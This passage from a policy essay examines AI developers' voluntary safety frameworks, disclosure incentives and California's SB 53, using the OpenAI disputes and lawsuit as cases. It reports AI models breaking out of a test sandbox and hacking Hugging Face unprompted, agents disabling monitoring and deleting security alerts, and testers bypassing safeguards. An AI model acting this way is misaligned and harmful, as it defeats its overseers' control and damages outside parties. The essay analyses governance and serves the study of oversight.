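The SaferAI scores, with a median of 18% and a best of 34%, show how much substance is missing. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it took the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median:

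| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

If companies readily copied each other's good practices, the two columns would be much closer together. The gap is widest in governance. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could set them up without any new science. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is weak because companies haven't adopted what is available, while the low ceiling for setting limits may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

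Companies also can't copy a practice that none of them has adopted. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. METR won terms close to such a promise from Anthropic in October 2026, but through negotiation, not because Anthropic was copying another company.

The 54% figure is a little too high. The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company could earn marks for a badly designed process or one it never followed. Companies outside the five that lead in AI capabilities got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, scored 90% both for its risk committee and for promising yearly external audits. Such promises may be easier to make for a company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework,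 which unsurprisingly fits SaferAI's criteria. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

Still, the comparison supports the defenders' point about feasibility, since a company can hardly call a risk committee or an external audit impractical when a competitor has promised one. But it doesn't show that companies give in to this kind of pressure.

### Late and missing system cards

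In the spring of 2025 several developers fell behind on system cards, which had seemed the most settled part of safety reporting. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its most powerful new models, and had made similar promises to the G7 countries and in Seoul. On April 2 a spokesperson said that the model had been tested for safety and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't appeared. Google published a technical report in mid-April, and critics complained that it lacked detail.

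OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out long online investigations, weeks after releasing the product. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model "is not a frontier model". Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although it had committed to sharing test results, according to Stelling and colleagues.

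Some of these lapses are more serious than others. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is reasonable if the model added nothing dangerous to what was already available, but OpenAI made that judgment itself. A late card is better than none, but it comes out after customers have started using the model and most reporters have stopped covering it. Google said it had already finished the testing, so its delay in explaining it to outsiders was also odd.

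Each company may have relaxed because it saw the others doing so, or they may all have felt the same pressure at once. The timing fits both explanations equally well. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that standards were slipping across the industry. The new American administration had also made clear that it wanted lighter regulation. Either way, three companies had published system cards for years, yet they still published late or not at all when they were in a hurry.

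### Standards that depend on competitors

Several developers' frameworks take competitors' models into account. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta below it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision that lets the company justify a release by how little risk the release adds to what competitors have already created.

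Suppose two companies take turns raising the risk they accept, each going up to 10% above the other's level. No single step looks reckless, but after ten steps the accepted risk could be about 2.6 times what it was at the start, and each company could truthfully say that it stayed close to the industry norm.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair concern, and a careful company that loses its customers may not make the world safer. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and a standard that depends on what competitors do can hold only if at least one of them has a fixed standard.

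In its current policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it could match them at a similar cost. GovAI's researchers welcomed this promise as support for a "race to the top" and urged other companies to copy it. It would work best if competitors published enough about their safeguards for Anthropic to judge them, but few do.

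### The record in 2026

The broadest recent comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and still the newest edition in early December. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. Eight of the nine had also received grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework published? |
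|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

One company improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. Meta rose after publishing a more detailed framework and doing more testing. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, though the institute had credited it in December with sharing more about its risk assessments. For the first time, xAI also didn't return the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers noted that its framework doesn't tie release decisions to whether a threshold has been breached.

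The grades are a rough measure. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. The institute also added indicators on military use and serious incidents, which could have lowered some grades even if the companies' conduct hadn't changed. The experts relied mainly on public information, so they couldn't easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders' documents were raising the other companies' standards.

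The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing only partly supports this. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had released version 3.0 by the end of that year. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, so it may have followed the trend as much as led it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more cautiously that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

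When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it introduced periodic risk reports and a public roadmap. GovAI's researchers hoped other companies would copy these but feared they would copy only the decision to drop the promise. As of early December 2026, no other developer seems to have started publishing periodic risk reports. OpenAI came closest with its September proposal for structured safety documents during training.

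Public challenges have produced faster results. OpenAI almost immediately matched Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators, and within about two months it had signed agreements, though on weaker terms. It would probably have moved more slowly if its main competitor hadn't gone first. Sam Altman was answering a public statement that the industry was discussing, whereas few people outside the industry would notice if OpenAI never published a risk report.

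System cards have improved since 2025. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon with a safety report that Mowshowitz called "robust" in *AI #190*, though he hadn't yet reviewed it in detail. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models with a system card in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. But California law now requires such reports, so prompt publication is no longer good evidence that the companies hold each other to a standard.

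### When candour costs more than silence

A company that publishes more gives its critics more to work with. In the 2026 index, for example, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only against Anthropic, which had published limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were actively looking for defence work. The Future of Life Institute attributed the difference partly to Anthropic's early move into national security and a reported link between its model and a strike on a school. Anthropic still received the best grade for current harms, but a reader who saw only the written comments could have thought it was the worst offender.

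In *Greenwash* (2011), Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell presented an economic model of companies that publicize their environmental successes and hide their failures. In the model, a company may or may not know how much damage it has done. It can disclose everything it knows, disclose only the good news or stay silent. An activist group may then investigate, and it punishes a company that it catches disclosing only the good news. Lyon and Maxwell found that this threat makes some companies more open, but that under certain conditions it makes a company disclose less.

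An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose a developer knows that one of its two safeguards works and the other doesn't. Readers give it 100 points for each safeguard they are sure works, and fewer points when they have to guess. If the developer says nothing, readers think each safeguard has a 70% chance of working if they trust the developer and a 30% chance if they don't. If it shows only the safeguard that works, readers become suspicious of the other and lower its chance to 50% for a trusted developer and 20% for a distrusted one.

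| What the developer publishes | Trusted developer | Distrusted developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 100 | 100 |
| Only the good result, with no penalty | 150 | 120 |
| Only the good result, with an expected penalty of 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Nothing | 140 | 60 |

Without a penalty for misleading reports, both developers publish only the good result. With the penalty, the distrusted developer does best by publishing everything, because readers already expect the worst and one proven success improves its reputation. The trusted developer does best by publishing nothing, so readers learn less about it than they would without the penalty.

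Under this model, harsh criticism of selective reports would therefore be most likely to silence the companies with the best reputations. Anthropic hasn't gone silent so far, since it added risk reports to its policy in the same revision that drew so much criticism. But a company's lawyers could easily cite that criticism to argue against the next disclosure.

Silence works in the example because nobody punishes it. If criticism of silence took 50 points from the trusted developer, it would be left with 90 and would do better to publish both results. Critics can try to create this pressure by questioning silent competitors whenever they criticize an open one. If a developer admits a training mistake, a reviewer can explain why it matters and, in the same article, ask each competitor by name whether it made the same one. Readers then see that the others haven't answered, and the company that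 admitted the mistake isn't the only one to get bad publicity.

This remedy is easy to apply, but a competitor can ignore the question or give an answer that nobody can check, as Google did when the Midas Project asked about Deep Think. Critics would also have to spend time on companies that give them little to write about. Indexes reduce that work because they grade every company on the same list. DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades for their frameworks because they had none, and staying silent would not have raised those grades.

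Lyon and Maxwell proposed a different remedy. In their model, a company can get away with silence partly because it might not know its own environmental record. If governments encourage companies to adopt management systems that measure their environmental impact, readers can no longer assume that a silent company simply doesn't know. The equivalent for AI would be to ensure that every developer runs certain tests, whether or not it has to publish all the results. A developer known to have run a test would then have to explain why it wasn't reporting the score.

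### What happened to Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to raise its own standards after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required its members to adopt codes of good practice. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

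Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the reports that American law required factories to file on how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. They adjusted for the kind of factory and compared members with other chemical companies up to 1996. Members cleaned up no faster than companies that had never joined and, if anything, improved more slowly.

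King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A heavy polluter has good reason to join a programme that lacks them, because membership improves its image and nobody checks whether it deserves that. The study doesn't show that Responsible Care made anyone pollute more. It also can't rule out that non-members were copying the codes, in which case the programme would have helped the whole industry, but comparing members with non-members would not have shown the benefit.

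The Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care in its early years. Companies gained some credit by signing, and those that never published a framework suffered little for it. But nobody can repeat King and Lenox's test on AI companies, because there are no figures for them equivalent to those on toxic releases. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly have to grade what companies write and disclose.

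### When pretending turns into practice

Patrick Haack, Dirk Martignoni and Dennis Schoeneborn are more hopeful about insincere adoption. Their 2021 paper, *A Bait-and-Switch Model of Corporate Social Responsibility*, describes companies moving between three states: not adopting a practice, adopting it for show and adopting it in earnest. The model is a Markov chain, in which a company has a certain chance of moving from its current state to another in each period. Strict scrutiny from the beginning discourages companies from adopting for show, but it also keeps out some that would have become sincere later. So a practice may spread further in the end if outsiders can see little at first, which lets many companies join easily, and scrutiny tightens once they have.

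Companies might become sincere because the people they hire to run the new programme take it seriously, or because employees and customers start to expect what the company has announced. Karnofsky describes Anthropic's staff pointing to the next safeguards report, which is an example of pressure from employees, though Anthropic was largely sincere already.

Whether accepting lax scrutiny is worthwhile depends on how quickly companies that adopt a practice for show become sincere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under strict scrutiny 20 companies out of 100 adopt a practice sincerely and the rest don't adopt it, while under lax scrutiny 80 adopt it for show. If a tenth of the remaining pretenders become sincere each year, lax scrutiny produces about 22 sincere companies after three years, more than strict scrutiny does. If only one in fifty becomes sincere each year, lax scrutiny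 takes fifteen years to catch up. It takes longer, and may never catch up, if some sincere companies lapse in the meantime.

King and Lenox's findings don't contradict this model. They studied Responsible Care while its standards were still lax, and Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn would not expect much from a programme that attracts pretenders and never tightens its standards. For AI, the important disagreement is over whether standards will tighten in time and whether companies will change in the right direction before then.

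AI companies' record so far is mixed. Meta seems to have become more serious about its framework, while xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. The embedded evaluators and the new laws could be the start of a stricter phase. But chemical companies had a decade to become sincere while their emissions slowly fell, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. A company that adopted a framework for show in 2025 may have to rely on it long before the company takes it seriously.

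## Does the force of law make defensive documents binding?

King and Lenox blamed Responsible Care's poor results on its lack of penalties. Their diagnosis suggests that a self-protective document makes AI safer only if somebody can punish the developer for lying in it or breaking its promises. People who hold this view agree with the skeptics about purely voluntary frameworks, which a company can ignore or rewrite with little consequence, but side with the defenders when a regulator can enforce the framework, because a company that wants to protect itself then has a reason to keep its word.

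The studies of other fields mostly fit this view. Gujarat's worst polluters cut their emissions after honest audits, probably because they expected the regulator to act on the results. Governments that signed human rights treaties faced no comparable penalty, and researchers still disagree about whether signing improved their conduct.

A penalty can hold a company to its promise only if the promise is definite enough to break, someone outside the company learns of the breach, and the penalty exceeds what the company gained from it. But an AI developer writes its own promises, so it can avoid penalties by never promising anything definite. California's SB 53 has been a test of how much this matters since it took effect in January 2026.

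### What SB 53 punishes

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework if they train models with more than 10^26 calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally, according to the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law leaves the content to the company, so a framework with a high threshold and a weak safeguard can satisfy it as long as it describes both.

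The company must follow its framework. It may change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. The company could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model it couldn't have released under the old version, and explain the change up to a month later.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages that risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It makes an exception for statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a company that skips a required safeguard because it misread its own framework has still broken the framework, even if the mistake was honest.

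The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban on misleading claims. A danger counts only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A misleading claim about a lesser danger would be illegal only if it broke another law.

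Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. But the attorney general has few ways to discover violations. Developers must report the most serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal models. Employees responsible for managing those risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. The law provides no inspectors or auditors. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to answer the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

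### How much a million dollars matters

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At about $55 million a day, the company would take in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes. Gallagher argues that a fine of this size does little to deter a company that wants to release a model.

Following the framework could cost a company more than the fine for breaking it, which supports her view. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $384 million a week. If following the framework delayed a model by one week, and the delay lost only 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose $3.8 million. That is almost four times the maximum fine of $1 million, so the delay would cost more even if the company were certain to be caught. If it expected to escape detection half the time, its expected fine would be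 at most $500,000.

The fines may add up, though, because the limit applies to each violation and the law doesn't explain how to count violations. Using a model for a month without a required safeguard could be one violation or thirty. A lawsuit would also harm the company in ways beyond the fine. Its staff would have to answer questions under oath, its rivals would mention the case to customers, and investors would want to know what else it had left out. If the company sells itself as the careful one, a court finding that it had lied about safety could cost it much more than $1 million. But this argument again relies on embarrassment, although a judge would make the accusation more credible.

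### OpenAI's missing safeguards

The law's first test came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had questioned Google about Deep Think, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group said a High model required safeguards against misalignment, such as protection against deception or sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them.

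OpenAI had already called the wording ambiguous in the system card and limited the safeguards to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The card made this hard to check. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, including a public test of how well models carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI also acknowledged that it reviewed its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which did not protect against harm well enough to meet the standard of a full set of safeguards.

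OpenAI also used two standards of caution in the same document. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it could not rule that out. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker than its tests for hacking. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both questions, its own reading of the framework would have required the extra safeguards. The Midas Project made a similar objection, pointing out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work.

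Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI called it ambiguous to avoid admitting a breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it whenever it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

A court could have settled what the words meant. OpenAI's good faith might have protected it against a charge of making a misleading statement, but not against a charge of failing to follow its framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action followed. The complaint, the first serious one under the law, led OpenAI to promise to make its intended meaning clearer in later versions, which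 would narrow the rule.

### The breach in July

During a test of their hacking ability in July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack another company.

The breach reopened the February dispute and weakened OpenAI's position. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long, but the models in the July attack reportedly did so for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI may have chosen the autonomy argument in February for legal reasons, but critics could now use it as the standard for the next model. Elster described this constraint, in which a speaker has to keep to a principle he adopted for convenience.

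Critics also asked whether OpenAI had reached its highest threshold, Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, described two ways a model can reach it. It can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level.

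Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the Critical threshold. He conceded that OpenAI could dispute this, since the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the July attack may not have involved the most severe kind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

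On August 7, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On August 18, it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. It began releasing a restricted version two days later.

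It isn't clear whether the framework required these pauses. It requires OpenAI to halt development once a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before announcing that a model had reached that level. But the framework also lets development resume once the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI may have done this before the restart. So the company could have followed its rule, or it could have decided what to do only after the breach and described that decision in the framework's terms.

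### What came from the text and what came from the breach

The February and July disputes can be roughly compared, because critics quoted the same framework in both, but only the July dispute followed an accident. In February, the Midas Project used the text to identify a specific missing safeguard. OpenAI defended itself in response, but did not delay the model or announce that it would add the safeguard. After the breach, it paused training, restricted a model and spent more on monitoring.

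The breach therefore seems to have caused most of the changes in OpenAI's behavior. It would have caused some of them even if OpenAI had never published a framework, since no developer can easily carry on as normal after its systems attack another company. Outsiders also didn't need the framework to learn of the breach. California alleges that OpenAI itself learned of it only when Hugging Face told them.

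The text mainly influenced what people could ask OpenAI to explain. A reporter could ask whether the models met a published definition that required the company to stop. Without the text, she could still have asked whether the models were too dangerous, but the company could have replied that it took safety seriously. The more specific question may have made it harder for OpenAI to release Astra without a Critical rating, though the breach itself would also have made a lower rating difficult to defend.

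The safeguards in dispute were meant for cases where a model inside the company acts against its developer's intentions, which is close to what happened in July. A court order in February might have led OpenAI to build better monitoring sooner, but it might not have prevented the breach, which involved other models in a test environment with its own weaknesses.

### The attorney general's case

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents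 involving its AI models*, OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organizations and published its findings.

Bonta sued on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter to the case. But the state based its first major lawsuit over the safety of advanced AI development mainly on much older laws that don't mention AI.

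The remedies may be one reason. Under the unfair competition law, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Four hundred such penalties would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But the state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

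SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may be another reason. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach fit neither category and that SB 53 therefore didn't require it to report the breach to the state.

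Even so, published safety claims are important to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled the public by saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. If the court agrees, OpenAI's assurances will have increased its liability. The intermediate view depends on this effect, because a company that knows its assurances can be used as evidence against it has a reason to make them true.

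OpenAI also used its publications as a defence. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major developer had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed detailed technical reports and independent reports among the steps OpenAI had taken since the breach. Bonta complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts", and had refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. Yet the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A government that can demand answers can evidently learn things that readers of a system card cannot, although it may have to press the company for them.

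No court had ruled on these allegations by early December 2026, so the case can't yet show that enforcement works. It does show that a regulator will act after a spectacular failure, but the February complaint about missing safeguards, made before anyone was harmed, led to no public action.

### Anthropic writes a second framework

Anthropic responded differently. It had supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so breaking them does not by itself violate the legally required framework.

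When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework was meant to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and that much of it reflected practices the company had followed for years. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what Anthropic thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

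This explanation is reasonable. A company that experiments with its safety rules will sometimes set goals it can't meet, as Anthropic did with its early security standards. If every missed goal could lead to a lawsuit, the company would set fewer ambitious goals. Keeping the ambitious document separate lets the company go on experimenting, but the state can then enforce only the less ambitious one.

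SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, not just to its official framework. Anthropic could therefore be penalized for a false claim in a risk report or in its voluntary policy. It would face less legal risk for making an honest promise there and later failing to keep it.

Making the Responsible Scaling Policy legally binding would also have achieved less than critics might expect. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it published the new version of the policy and explained the change, and SB 53 would have required little more. The law would have mattered only if Anthropic had broken the promise while it was still in the policy, which the company could avoid by withdrawing the promise first.

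An outside review would not solve this problem by itself. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. The audit would then certify a case of means–ends decoupling, in which a company follows its rules but the rules don't achieve their purpose.

### Does liability make companies say less?

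A developer that fears lawsuits can reduce its risk either by making its documents more accurate or by putting less in them. The intermediate view assumes it will make them more accurate. Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that at least some companies will leave some things out, and OpenAI's plan to clarify its framework would also leave it with fewer duties than it has under the critics' reading.

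Bonta's complaint gives company lawyers more reason to worry about candour because, according to the Associated Press, it cites two of OpenAI's own disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research suggesting that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

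The GPT-5.3-Codex card similarly reports that outside testers found six ways to get past one of OpenAI's safeguards consistently, and that a British government team developed another in about ten hours. In one simulated attack, the model found a flaw that OpenAI hadn't noticed, used it to delete security alerts, and kept attempting something similar after the company fixed the flaw. These results would help anyone trying to prove that the July breach was foreseeable. But OpenAI published the card a month after SB 53 took effect, so the law evidently didn't stop it from disclosing unflattering results. It will be more useful to compare that card with the ones OpenAI publishes now that a state has sued it.

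Several features of SB 53 reduce the risk that developers will stay silent. A large developer violates the law if it publishes nothing, whereas companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model are free to do so. The good-faith exception protects honest judgements that turn out to be wrong. A company that redacts part of a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, which would let the attorney general check later whether the reason was genuine.

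The law also lets companies give the state incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal models in confidence, since both are exempt from California's public records law. Companies may be franker with an official than with the public, and the official may be able to act on what they report. But critics can't contradict a report they never see. California is giving up outside criticism of these reports in the hope of getting more honest information, and relying on officials to use it well.

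Liability will probably make lawyers more likely to cut promises from a document than test results. A company that accurately reports a past test result has little to fear from the ban on false statements. A promise to run a test every three months is much riskier, because unforeseen events may prevent the company from keeping it. If this is right, enforcement will make system cards more reliable but safety frameworks vaguer.

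### When self-regulation worked under the Clean Air Act

American air pollution law provides better evidence about how enforcement affects self-written promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when industrial facilities' commitments to police themselves led to better compliance and when they were only symbolic. They studied facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had made such commitments under a programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

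Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's willingness to behave well, but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

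The first finding supports the intermediate view, except that inspection matters more than the size of the fine. By that standard, oversight of AI developers is weak. An environmental inspector can visit a factory and measure its emissions, but SB 53 gives nobody a routine right to enter an AI company and test an internal model. If nobody can detect a violation, raising the maximum fine from $1 million to $100 million would do little to deter it.

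The second finding counts against trying to improve frameworks by threatening companies. Facilities that made promises under pressure may have been trying to get rid of the regulator, and had less reason to care about the promises afterwards. The document Anthropic wrote for the law is weaker than the one it wrote voluntarily, which fits this pattern. Inspecting every developer regularly would be more likely to help than demanding new promises from a company already in trouble.

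The third finding suggests that self-written rules will be least able to reform companies such as xAI, which released a model far above the company's own limit on dishonesty. Those companies' frameworks are also the ones the public most needs someone to check.

The comparison has limits. Short and Toffel studied facilities that chose to make commitments, and those facilities may have differed from others in ways that also affected their behaviour. Pollution regulators also had decades of experience and clear legal limits to enforce. An inspector at an AI company would have to judge whether the company had followed its own framework, using tests that experts still argue about.

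### Larger fines and required audits

European law allows much larger fines than California's. The EU AI Act has required the most advanced developers to have something like a safety framework since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue, compared with 26 minutes' under California's law. A fine that large could outweigh the gain from releasing a model early.

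The Commission had held these powers for only four months by early December 2026, so there is hardly any record to judge them by. Its access to documents and models may matter more than the fines. If it received a complaint like the one the Midas Project made in February, it could request the autonomy tests instead of relying on the summary in a system card.

Illinois has chosen a different addition, requiring audits by outsiders from 2028. California removed this kind of check from SB 53. An auditor could find broken promises before an accident exposed them, and a developer that expected an audit would have a reason to look for them first. The value of the audits will depend partly on whether developers choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat originally did.

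Audits will also depend on what developers have promised by then. An auditor can easily check whether a company tested a model before release or gave the required staff a copy of a report. Checking whether the company took "appropriate" precautions is much harder. If developers keep their legal frameworks vague, audits may mostly confirm that they followed vague rules. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a few specific requirements, such as a minimum standard for monitoring internal models, although any fixed rule might soon go out of date.

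State enforcement may end before these questions are settled. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump has signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. A federal law aimed only at AI safety frameworks would be less likely to block Bonta's lawsuit, because its main claims rest on laws that apply to any business.
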